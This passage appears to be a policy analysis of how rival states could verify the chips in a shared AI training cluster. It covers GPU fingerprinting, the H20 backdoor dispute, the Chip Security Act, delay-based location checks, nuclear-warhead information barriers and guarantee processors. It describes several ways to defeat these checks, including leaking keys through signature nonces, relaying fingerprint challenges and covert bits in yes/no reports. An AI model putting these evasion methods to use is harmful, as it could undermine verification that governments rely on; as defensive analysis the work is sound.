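*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes a method in which a GPU's many processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. A starting number, or seed, changes the conditions of the race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint on the same GPU. Inspectors can record the fingerprints for many seeds in advance and use each seed only once, which prevents anyone from replaying an old fingerprint.

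The experiment tested 24 rented H200 accelerators with two seeds and ten runs per seed, each run taking about 2.9 seconds. Eight of the ten runs served as the recorded fingerprint, and the other two were matched against it. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs identified it every time, though with a sample this small the true rate could be as low as 98.5%.

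In the joint run, this could help detect accelerators replaced after the inspectors have drawn their sample for microscope inspection. Both parties could record fingerprints for all 20,000 accelerators on arrival and repeat the test during training. Testing once an hour for 60 days would require 1,440 seeds. At eight recorded runs per seed, the preparation would occupy each accelerator for about nine hours. The two runs an hour during training would take less than 0.2% of its time.

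Accuracy is a bigger obstacle. Confirming that a slot still holds the same chip is easier than picking one chip out of 20,000, but hourly tests over the two-month run would add up to 28.8 million checks, and even one false alarm per million checks would produce about 29. Tee and Happel have also not established whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts, changes in temperature and ageing, and the accelerators in this cluster would run hot throughout.

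Some evidence suggests that timing measurements can stay stable under load. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured how long each processing unit of a GPU takes to reach different parts of memory. When they ran one consumer card, an RTX 5090, at full load for six hours, access times typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or about 0.025% of the average.

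Alpay and Alpay also report telling two chips apart with 100% accuracy, but the chips came from different products, one with 170 processing units and the other with 188. They acknowledge that this does not show that their method can distinguish two chips of the same model, and they cite earlier research for that. Their measurements could still expose a cheaper model sold as a B200, because a B200 consists of two dies and access from one to the other takes about 30 extra cycles. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses tiny rounding differences to identify a GPU's model. These differences do not identify the individual chip, so they would not reveal a swap between two accelerators of the same type.

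The supplying party would be the hardest opponent for any of these methods. A fingerprint is secure only if nobody can work out the right answer without the chip, and Tee and Happel note that testing this would be much easier with inside knowledge of how the GPU works, which Nvidia has. A replacement accelerator could also forward the question to the original chip, if that chip were still running on the same network. This would add a tiny fraction of a second to a test that takes almost three seconds.

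Fingerprints also don't reveal what a chip does. An accelerator that already contained a trojan when the parties registered it would pass every later fingerprint test.

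## The dispute over Nvidia's H20 and the Chip Security Act

In July 2025 China accused Nvidia of hiding controls in the H20, a weakened accelerator designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. A relying party in a shared cluster would fear the same kind of hidden control. Nobody has publicly proved or disproved the accusation. When China made it, the United States Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, a bill to detect the smuggling of AI chips. By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law.

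### The charge and the denial

The US government restricted H20 sales in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip and told it to explain itself and submit supporting documents. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could track users' locations or be shut down remotely.

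The regulator published no findings from an actual H20, such as suspicious firmware or a recording of an unexplained signal. It relied on what Americans had said in public. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who had designed chips himself, considered tracking technology readily available and largely built into Nvidia's products already. Independent experts agreed. Foster wanted rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. A Chinese official could reasonably infer that some Americans wanted an off switch and thought Nvidia could build one, but these statements were not evidence that the H20 contained one.

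Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, and in August summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to leave such features out, because their discovery would damage its sales everywhere. But it would have had the same reason to deny them if they existed, so the denial is weak evidence either way.

The *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, demanded convincing proof that the chips were secure. Nvidia probably could not have provided it, since even an H20 that matched its official layout could contain a circuit hidden by its designer.

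### What China did about buying the chips

China did not announce a finding against the H20 or a ban on it. In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had urged companies to avoid the chip, particularly for government work. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

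The regulator's accusation was about the H20, so extending the pressure to a different product suggests that it had other reasons too. CSIS notes that Beijing has used American export controls to justify large investments in domestic chip firms such as Biren and Moore Threads. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese leaders took offence when the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, talked of getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology. China may have sincerely suspected the chips and also found the suspicion useful.

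Beijing's later decisions fit that reading. The United States began to allow sales of the more powerful H200. According to press reports from January 2026, Chinese customs first blocked the chip, and Beijing then approved some purchases by large technology companies. Nvidia had offered no public proof in the meantime.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version a week later. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, puts the number of AI chips smuggled to China in 2024 at about 140,000, worth $5–7 billion.

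The bill has changed considerably since then. The table compares the original Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), with U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A reliable way to check for illegal diversion |
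| Must Commerce study ways to change how smuggled chips work? | Yes | No |
| Must Commerce study ways to check what chips compute? | Yes | No |
| Must Commerce impose further measures it finds appropriate? | Yes | No, but it may |
| Clause on kill switches | None | Included |

Under the 2026 text, the Commerce Department would require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent abroad. This could be a periodic inspection, a declaration by an American company that controls the chips, a location check based on signal delay, or another method that Commerce accepts, so it need not be part of the chip itself. Commerce could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. None of this would apply to chips inside the United States.

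In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that inspections only have to be "periodic", so an owner who knew the date could move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman also calculates that further measures might not take effect until about four years after the bill becomes law. Both objections look right. Rehman would make the record of locations compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty.

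These rules would cover the example cluster, because its 20,000 American accelerators would have been exported to a third country. Commerce could therefore require a mechanism that China had not agreed to, unless the two governments settled the matter in their own agreement.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A delay-based location check measures how quickly a chip answers a landmark server, which is a computer at a known place. The server sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signed number. The server then checks the signature and records the delay.

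Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the signal has made the journey twice, so the chip's distance *d* in kilometres cannot be more than

*d* ≤ 200 × *t* / 2 = 100 × *t*.

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 400 kilometres of that server. A chip in southern China, about 2,000 kilometres away, would need at least 20 milliseconds. Using servers in several places can narrow down the chip's possible location further.

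Real cables take detours, and network equipment adds delay, so the true distance is usually well below the limit. In TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, the former engineer Tim Fist expects the method to identify the country. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects it to place a chip within about 50 miles, or 80 kilometres. With a single server, that precision would require the whole exchange, including the time the chip needs to sign, to take less than 0.8 milliseconds. This is feasible only with a nearby server and a direct connection, whereas determining whether a chip is in Malaysia or China is much easier.

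CSIS reports that critics warn a state could fool the check with proxies, virtual private networks or artificial delays. That warning applies to a system that tries to calculate an exact position from the delays, but it is much less convincing for one that only sets a maximum distance, because all these tricks slow the reply and make the chip look farther away. A smuggler would do better to extract the chip's key and use it on an ordinary computer near the server. Researchers have extracted similar keys from Intel and AMD processors, though not from Nvidia's GPUs.

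Even an accurate location check would not show who was using a chip. CSIS points out that a chip in Singapore could serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. A missing reply is also ambiguous, because the owner may have switched the chip off or keep the data centre offline. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that offline sites could choose inspections instead.

Cost is a weaker objection. CSIS calls the engineering burden "significant," but estimates that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year. By comparison, it estimates that designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million.

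Companies may want to locate their own chips anyway. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two sources said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, already uses similar technology to protect its AI chips from theft. Alphabet designs and owns those chips, so it does not have to trust a foreign supplier with their location.

In the example run, both governments would already know where the cluster was, so the location check would tell them little. It would also require the chips to send regular messages out of the building. In some common signature schemes, the signer chooses a new secret number for each signature, and anyone with the signing key can later recover that number. If Nvidia had kept a copy of a chip's signing key, a malicious chip could hide a 32-byte encryption key in the secret number and leak it in a single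 reply. Chinese inspectors would see only a valid signature. Inspections would be better for a joint run, since both parties would already have people on site.

### What the text says about kill switches

A location check does not need to read a chip's data or stop it from working. The June 2026 text of the bill states that "nothing in this section may be construed to direct" Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch, or that "meaningfully undermine" its cybersecurity. This is weaker than the explicit ban on backdoors, kill switches and spyware that supporters argue the bill contains.

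The bill would neither order Commerce to demand a kill switch nor make one illegal. Nvidia could still add one voluntarily, and the same clause leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact and does not mention backdoors by name. An American court might still read the clause as a serious limit on Commerce, but it would do little to reassure a Chinese official worried about a secret order from an intelligence agency.

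The clause was already in the U.S. Congress's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, about two weeks before China summoned Nvidia. Some in Congress were therefore moving away from shutdown features before the dispute began. But the original bill, with its study of how to modify smuggled chips, was public, and the bill's supporters could not promise what a later Congress would do.

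### The Clipper chip

Opponents compare the bill to an American plan from the 1990s for the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. The National Security Agency helped to design the chip. Every chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half. With legal authorisation, investigators could obtain both halves and listen to the calls.

To make this possible, each call began with a block of data that identified the chip and contained the call's key in encrypted form. A 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from sending a false block. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would still be encrypted, but investigators could not recover its key. The government abandoned the plan after a public backlash.

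CSIS sees striking parallels between the Clipper chip and the Chip Security Act. It says European and Asian firms marketed alternatives to Clipper on grounds of privacy and sovereignty, while American companies lost business. It sees a similar risk for American AI chips, and notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which are not rivals of the United States, have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet partly because they worry about American control through its software.

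The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that Clipper was meant to give the government access to private communications, whereas a location check cannot read what a chip is computing. Clipper also used secret algorithms and required new hardware, while the location check could be a software update. Companies would run the check and would contact the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion.

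This is a good answer to the claim that a location check is a new Clipper chip. It does less to reassure a foreign buyer, who would still have to trust Nvidia's account of what later updates to the closed firmware did.

### What Nvidia said in public and in private

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

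Foster gave a different account in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he recalled that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing but answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests to confirm this, so the only source for the conversation is Foster, who sponsors the bill.

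His account is plausible because there is other evidence that the technology works. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and mentions working prototypes on H100 accelerators. The industry's objection may still hold for a worldwide system with millions of chips, which nobody has tried.

In December 2025, Nvidia also announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the results could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not discuss whether the software could prevent smuggling. Customers decide whether to install it. A smuggler presumably would not, so a government that wanted to catch smugglers would have to make something like it compulsory.

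Foster now plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. If the chips had to enforce that licence, they would need a built-in mechanism to prevent them from running without one. Chinese officials would then have a much stronger argument about backdoors than they had in July 2025.

### The bill in December 2026

In July 2026 senators moved to put the Chip Security Act into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year. They added the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts chip sales, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objection.

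The resignation of Nvidia's chief executive in November gave the measures new momentum. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson as seeing a growing consensus for limits on chip exports to China. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

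Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, explains that Scott's approval was the last one needed to include the three bills in the defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. On 5 December the defence bill had not yet passed, and negotiators can remove provisions late in the process. A year earlier they dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones.

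If the Chip Security Act became law that month, the June text would give Commerce until December 2027 to impose the first requirement. The requirement might not apply to a joint run that used chips exported before then, though Commerce could still ask where those chips were.

### American rules on Huawei's Ascend chips

The United States has discouraged the use of Chinese accelerators too. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D could violate American export controls. Its announcement referred to use "anywhere in the world", but the department later removed those words. China's commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory and threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce it.

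The American warning concerned how Huawei had obtained the chips. The Commerce Department presumed that they had been designed with American software or made with American equipment without the required licence. Whether an Ascend accelerator complies with these rules does not determine whether it contains a backdoor.

The US government has raised security concerns about Huawei's telephone equipment for many years and would probably have similar concerns about an Ascend cluster. If the roles in the example were reversed and Huawei supplied the 20,000 accelerators, American engineers would need an exemption from US export rules and some way to trust the firmware. They would also need the exemption if China only provided Ascend machines to recheck part of a training run done on American chips.

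### More than a denial

A supplier cannot settle an accusation like China's by repeatedly denying it, and an accuser can always point to something the chips might be able to do. Britain's inspectors had Huawei's source code and could describe specific flaws and ask for repairs. China's regulator gave Nvidia no specific flaw to explain, and Nvidia published nothing that would let outsiders check its denial.

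For a joint training run, the supplying party could disclose every way someone outside the cluster could identify, update or stop an accelerator. The two governments could then decide which of these functions to keep, and the relying party could test whether the chips behaved as described, though it might still miss a hidden function. Any undisclosed function found during the run would breach the agreement, even if the supplier called it harmless.

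The parties would have to include functions meant as safeguards. An American official might want the cluster to report its location so that nobody could move the accelerators to a secret Chinese site after the 60 days. A Chinese official would see the same function as a channel from the chips to a foreign government. China would have more reason to accept it if its own engineers had helped design the reporting device and could read every message before it left the building.

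## Measuring instruments for nuclear warheads that both sides had to trust

Since the late 1980s, physicists have tried to build an instrument that rival states could both trust to examine a nuclear warhead. Treaties between the United States and Russia mostly avoided the need for one by limiting missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count without learning how a warhead works. New START, the last of these treaties, expired in February 2026. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another.

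If a future treaty required warheads to be dismantled, their owner could present a fake and hide the real one, so inspectors would want proof that the warhead they were shown was genuine. A detector could recognise a warhead by the gamma rays and neutrons that its plutonium and uranium emit. But the same measurement would reveal details that nuclear states guard closely, including which materials the warhead contains, how much of each, and something about their arrangement.

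### An instrument that could leak or lie

The usual solution is an information barrier, which makes the secret measurement inside a closed system and shows inspectors only a yes or a no. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) defines the barrier to include both the equipment and the procedures around it.

An instrument built by the inspectors might record or transmit the warhead's secrets, while one built by the warhead's owner might approve anything. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) quotes a warning that an owner who also controls the inspection site "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". The owner therefore has to make sure that the instrument doesn't leak secrets (certification), and the inspectors have to make sure that its results are genuine (authentication).

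Either check is fairly easy alone, but each party wants to be the last to handle the instrument because the other could tamper with it afterwards. A presentation from Los Alamos National Laboratory lists this problem as "Who gets it last?" The inspectors might also want to take the instrument apart after the measurement, but that is when the owner has the most reason to refuse, because the instrument's memory may contain the secret.

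### Barriers built on ordinary computers

The instrument also needs a standard for what counts as a warhead. Some designs check for agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. Others compare the object's radiation with a template recorded from a reference warhead. Inspectors could choose the reference warhead at random from deployed missiles, since a state is unlikely to arm its own missiles with fakes.

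One of the earliest information barriers was CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology), which Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States began developing in the late 1980s. It checked warhead attributes with a high-resolution gamma detector. It ran custom software without a general-purpose operating system, so there was less code to inspect (Kütt and Glaser, 2019, *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*).

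Some later designs were more complex. For a joint project with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, American researchers built an instrument that measured six attributes and used five computers. Its successor needed only one computer but ran a version of Windows XP. Design guidelines by Geelhood (2001) had already recommended a minimal operating system or none, and software without unnecessary functions.

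The best-known template instrument is the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), from Sandia National Laboratories. *Arms Control Verification Technologies*, by Padilla and Valencia, describes it as two separate computers in a tamper-resistant case. The "red side" collects and analyses the classified data, while the "black side" handles the operator's instructions and sends out unclassified messages. A single dedicated connection links them, and a hand-held display shows only "yes", "no" or "failure".

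Template instruments such as TRIS can use a simple detector and finish within minutes, whereas attribute instruments may need hours. Even with the work divided between a "red" computer that handled secret data and a "black" one that did not, the inspectors still had to trust that the red computer was comparing real data, and the warhead's owner had to trust that it was not leaking secrets to the black one.

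Britain and Norway began developing a barrier together in 2007, the first such effort between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They built one prototype that detected cobalt-60, a harmless substitute for warhead material, and another that measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. They used a small modern microcontroller and published the circuit diagrams and software. According to the UK government (2010), the two countries swapped roles in a 2008 exercise, and Britain played a state without nuclear weapons inspecting a Norwegian site. Publishing the design made it much easier to examine, but a circuit diagram cannot show that a particular microcontroller matches it.

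Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that no information barrier had won both the owner's consent to use it on classified objects and the inspectors' confidence in its results. Rivals have accepted instruments for easier tasks. Under New START, inspectors used neutron counters to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were. A non-nuclear object has no warhead secrets to protect, so the counters did not need to hide much of what they measured.

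### A processor from the 1970s

*Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016) points out that the processor is likely to be the most complex part of such an instrument and therefore the hardest to check. Kütt and Glaser responded by using an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, while Nvidia's H100 accelerator has about 19 million times as many.

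In their instrument, a detector turns each gamma ray into a voltage pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy. A plug-in card converts the pulses into numbers, and the computer sorts about 262,000 of them by energy into 256 channels. It then merges these channels into 12 broad bins and compares the count in each bin, *M*ᵢ, with the count in the template, *T*ᵢ:

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ.

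A small result means the object resembles the reference. The two states would have to negotiate how small the result must be to pass, since genuine warheads of the same type differ slightly.

Kütt and Glaser used cobalt-60 as the genuine object and added a weak caesium-137 source to make the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the scores fell into two clearly separate groups. A measurement would take two to three minutes at the radiation levels expected in a real inspection. The program is only about 4,000 bytes, so a person could read all of it.

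They give two reasons to trust such an old chip. First, it has so little computing power that a useful backdoor would be hard to fit in. Second, the chip's makers would have had to plant a flaw in the 1970s that could defeat an instrument nobody had yet designed, and that flaw would have had to go unnoticed ever since. Enthusiasts have also photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and rebuilt it transistor by transistor, so inspectors would not have to rely on the manufacturer's account of how it works.

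The argument from age covers only chips that really are old. Manufacturers still produce the 6502, and a saboteur could make a new one with a trojan. Kütt and Glaser therefore want to examine the chips under an X-ray microscope and compare them with the known circuit, or to confirm when the chips were made. The argument also doesn't cover the plug-in cards, which are new. One of them contains a separate chip that handles every secret pulse before the old processor receives it.

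### Several copies, chosen at random

Random selection can settle the argument over who handles the instrument last. The two parties buy or build several identical copies together, and the owner of the warhead certifies all of them. The inspectors then choose one at random for the measurement and take one or more others home to take apart. These copies have never been near a warhead, so they hold no secret information about one. The remaining copies stay under joint seal as spares.

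Kowitt and colleagues describe a version in which the inspectors supply *n* copies and the owner destroys all but two while checking them. The parties then use the remaining two interchangeably. They give the chance that tampering goes undetected as

*p* = 2 / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

or about 2% with ten copies. But this is the chance that two particular copies both survive, so it applies only if the cheat needs both. If a single altered copy is enough to leak the secret, the chance that it survives is 2/*n*, or 20% with ten copies. The parties would need 90 copies to bring that down to about 2%.

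Los Alamos calls random selection complex and expensive, and recommends it only when necessary. It also works only if inspectors can recognise tampering, as does the sampling of accelerators.

### Measuring without recording the secret

Other researchers have tried to keep the secret out of the instrument. FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes a 2014 proposal in which "sensitive information is never measured and so does not need to be hidden". The proposal is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a claim without revealing anything else.

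*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the idea with detectors that contain no electronics. These hold tiny droplets of superheated liquid, which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. Suppose the parties agree that every detector should end with 1,000 bubbles, and the owner knows a genuine warhead will add 300 at one position. The owner secretly puts 700 bubbles in the detector there beforehand. At a position where the warhead will add 450, the owner starts with 550. The inspectors can detect a fake because it produces uneven totals, but a genuine warhead brings every detector to about 1,000, so they learn nothing about its shape.

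A dishonest owner could prepare one set of detectors for the reference warhead and another to suit the fake, so the inspectors decide at random which set goes with which object. The owner would then escape detection half the time in one round, but only about 3% of the time over five rounds with fresh detectors.

*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2016) proposed another method and tested it in simulations. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) reported the first experiment, which took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and distinguished stand-ins for genuine warheads from stand-ins for fake ones.

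The method sends X-rays through the object, where each isotope absorbs particular energies. The beam then strikes a foil containing the same isotopes in amounts that only the owner knows. The foil absorbs some of the remaining X-rays at those energies and re-emits some of that energy towards a detector. Inspectors cannot tell whether a weak signal comes from a lot of plutonium in the warhead or very little in the foil. But if they measure the reference and the candidate with the same foil, the signals should match.

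This still requires a detector with electronics, but the owner does not depend on those electronics to protect the secret, because the foil scrambles it before it reaches the detector. So in principle the inspectors could bring a detector they trust. They would still have to make sure that nobody changed the foil between measurements.

The owner must also limit the number of measurements, because many readings that each look harmless can together reveal a secret. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) reconstructs simple layered spheres from 1,030 simulated readings, each a single number. The paper assumes that the spheres are symmetrical and leaves out the foil, so it does not break the full method.

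Kowitt and colleagues combine a foil with an information barrier that has no software. Their instrument fires a pulse of neutrons through a uranium sample at a detector two metres away. Slower neutrons arrive later, so the arrival time indicates the energy. The circuit counts neutrons that arrive between 54 and 58 microseconds after the pulse, which have energies that uranium-235 absorbs strongly. It divides this count by the count from a later interval, when the arriving neutrons have energies that uranium-235 does not absorb strongly. The circuit discards everything else and shows each count on a row of lights.

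The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The circuit has about 500 parts, most of them large enough to check one by one, and the raw signal passes through only 15 of them. But the samples were thin plates, and the experiment did not test plutonium or fakes with the wrong shape. Someone would also have to check the detector, its power supply and the neutron source.

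### Can anyone prove an electronic system clean?

Cankaya argues against chips that two rivals must both trust, quoting "one review" as finding "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The link goes to the 2016 paper by Kemp and colleagues, which is a research paper, not a review. Kemp and colleagues were promoting a method designed to avoid relying on electronics, so they had an interest in stressing the weaknesses of electronics.

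It still holds as a general statement about electronics. Kowitt and colleagues wrote in 2026 that inspectors cannot rule out undeclared logic among millions of transistors about 50 nanometres in scale. That is slightly too pessimistic, because Puschner's team found every planted change on a 40-nanometre chip, though they needed a trusted design to compare it with. Mathematical proofs can rule out particular faults in software, but they don't show that the chip running it can be trusted.

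The statement is weaker for very small systems, because inspectors can examine every transistor of a 6502 processor or X-ray the 15 parts that carry a raw signal. Kowitt and colleagues concede that someone could still substitute a doctored part, and they have not worked out how much testing would be enough. Whether an instrument is "accepted" is also partly a political decision, and no treaty has yet forced two governments to decide how much evidence they need before using such an instrument on a real warhead.

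### What could work in a training cluster

In the example run, China and the United States would both know the code and the data, so a checking instrument that leaked information would be less dangerous than in a warhead inspection. It might still expose the chip's design or release the weights early. False readings would be just as dangerous as in a warhead inspection.

Limiting the output to yes or no would also work well for AI training. A device could check an hour of training and report only whether the results matched. But a rigged device that could give any sequence of answers could leak 180 bytes through 1,440 hourly reports, enough for five encryption keys. Honest training should produce almost no mismatches, so the parties could stop and investigate after the third. That would limit the leak to about 29 bits. Cankaya likewise recommends agreeing in advance how many faults to tolerate.

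As another precaution, modelled on the reference warhead, inspectors could take accelerators at random from data centres that American companies use for their own work and compare them under a microscope with those delivered for the joint run. A difference would suggest that someone had altered the delivered chips, but the comparison would not reveal a trojan in the design itself.

Random selection would suit small checking devices, because the parties could afford to buy dozens and destroy most of them, but they could not do the same with 20,000 accelerators.

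The most obvious limit of the vintage processor is that it suits only tiny tasks. A 6502 running at one million cycles per second can read at most one byte per cycle, so it would need at least 23 days to read one two-terabyte checkpoint, and the cluster saves one every hour. It could still compare two 32-byte fingerprints. *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (Negus, Goss and colleagues, 2024) notes that even in arms control, information barriers typically restrict processing and require custom hardware. Cankaya tries to keep the advantages of simplicity by having simple trusted devices direct untrusted accelerators and by controlling the data with optical parts that both sides can inspect.

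Physical zero-knowledge measurement has no direct equivalent for AI training, because no beam can pass through a trillion weights and show whether honest training produced them. A mathematical zero-knowledge proof could do something similar. The cluster would prove that it had run the agreed computation, and China could check the proof on its own computers without trusting the American chips that produced it. Cankaya treats such proofs as a fallback to adopt if they become practical.

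## A security processor designed by both sides

The nuclear instruments were small devices designed to monitor a dangerous object for two governments. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for AI chips. A small "guarantee processor" would sit beside each accelerator, with both sealed inside an enclosure that detects tampering. The processor would either report on what the accelerator did or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Its design would be public, so that nobody had to rely on the accelerator maker's claims. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work, which is known as FlexHEG.

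The proposal mainly concerns states that want to prove a claim about their own AI work without revealing the details, for example that a model used less than an agreed amount of computing. In a joint run, the same device could check that each accelerator followed the agreed program. It could also encrypt everything that left the accelerator, so that neither government could take a usable checkpoint.

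### What the guarantee processor can see

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, prefer a design they call an interlock, in which all data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor on their way into or out of the accelerator. Adapted to a joint run, it would work roughly like this:

1. The two parties load the list of operations that the agreed code should produce.
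2. The guarantee processors exchange encryption keys only with approved partners, which fixes the accelerators that can take part.
3. During training, the software declares each operation as it happens, such as multiplying two particular blocks of numbers.
4. The guarantee processor picks some operations at random, reads the inputs from the accelerator's memory, repeats the arithmetic and compares the results.
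5. It signs a report. If the parties have given it the power to enforce rules, it can also refuse to pass data on.

Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell accelerator, so that it can recheck about 0.5% of the accelerator's work. If the results to recheck were chosen at random, an accelerator that falsified 1,000 results would almost certainly be caught, and one that falsified 100 would have a 41% chance of being caught. A single false result would nearly always go undetected.

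These figures assume that the guarantee processor gets accurate data, but a compromised accelerator could send it false data. The accelerator generates its own performance counters, and a list of the instructions sent to it is useful only if it carried them out. A request to read the memory directly has to travel through several other components, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker might forge the answer. A trojan could return the correct numbers to the guarantee processor and use different ones in the training.

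Network traffic and power use are harder to fake than memory readings because the guarantee processor can measure them from outside. An altered gradient also has to leave its accelerator to affect the other 19,999. Petrie and Aarne leave several questions for later research, including whether an attacker who could forge memory readings but not traffic could still fake a convincing record of the whole run.

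The easiest place to add an interlock is the network card, which operators can already replace. Amazon, for example, uses its own cards in Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks. But accelerators in the same rack exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the card. To cover NVLink traffic, the interlock on an H100 would have to handle 900 gigabytes per second, about nine times as much as the fastest network cards. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of this traffic would take the equivalent of 3% of the accelerator's computing power.

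Computing power also conflicts with simplicity. A 192nd of a Blackwell accelerator has about a billion transistors, roughly 70 times as many as the largest chip in Puschner's inspection test. A guarantee processor that did much less arithmetic would be easier to inspect but would catch less.

### A box that neither side can open

The enclosure has to stop anyone from bypassing the guarantee processor or reading its keys. A common method is to embed a fine wire mesh in the walls and constantly measure its electrical resistance, which changes if someone drills through. Other sensors can watch for lasers, radiation, voltage spikes and sudden cooling. If the mesh or a sensor detects an attack, the device erases its keys. It could also destroy the accelerator by discharging a capacitor into it, by permanently altering tiny fuses on the chip, or by igniting a small amount of nanothermite, a material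 that burns very hot.

Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. In a joint run, the parties should probably leave out the destructive part. Both would have inspectors on site, so a tamper-evident enclosure would be enough, and a relying party that fears a hidden off switch will not want explosives next to its chips.

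When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four products had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such devices. IBM and Private Machines sold them, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. Petrie and Aarne still think states can likely defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. Even a high cost might not deter someone trying to steal the model, because they may need to open only one device.

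Accelerators are also hard to seal, and they break down. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall. Hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training, and at that rate the example run would have about 445. Restarting the machine would fix some of these. For the rest, technicians would have to open an enclosure or leave the accelerators inside it idle, so the parties would need spare sealed units from the start.

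### Starting from an existing design

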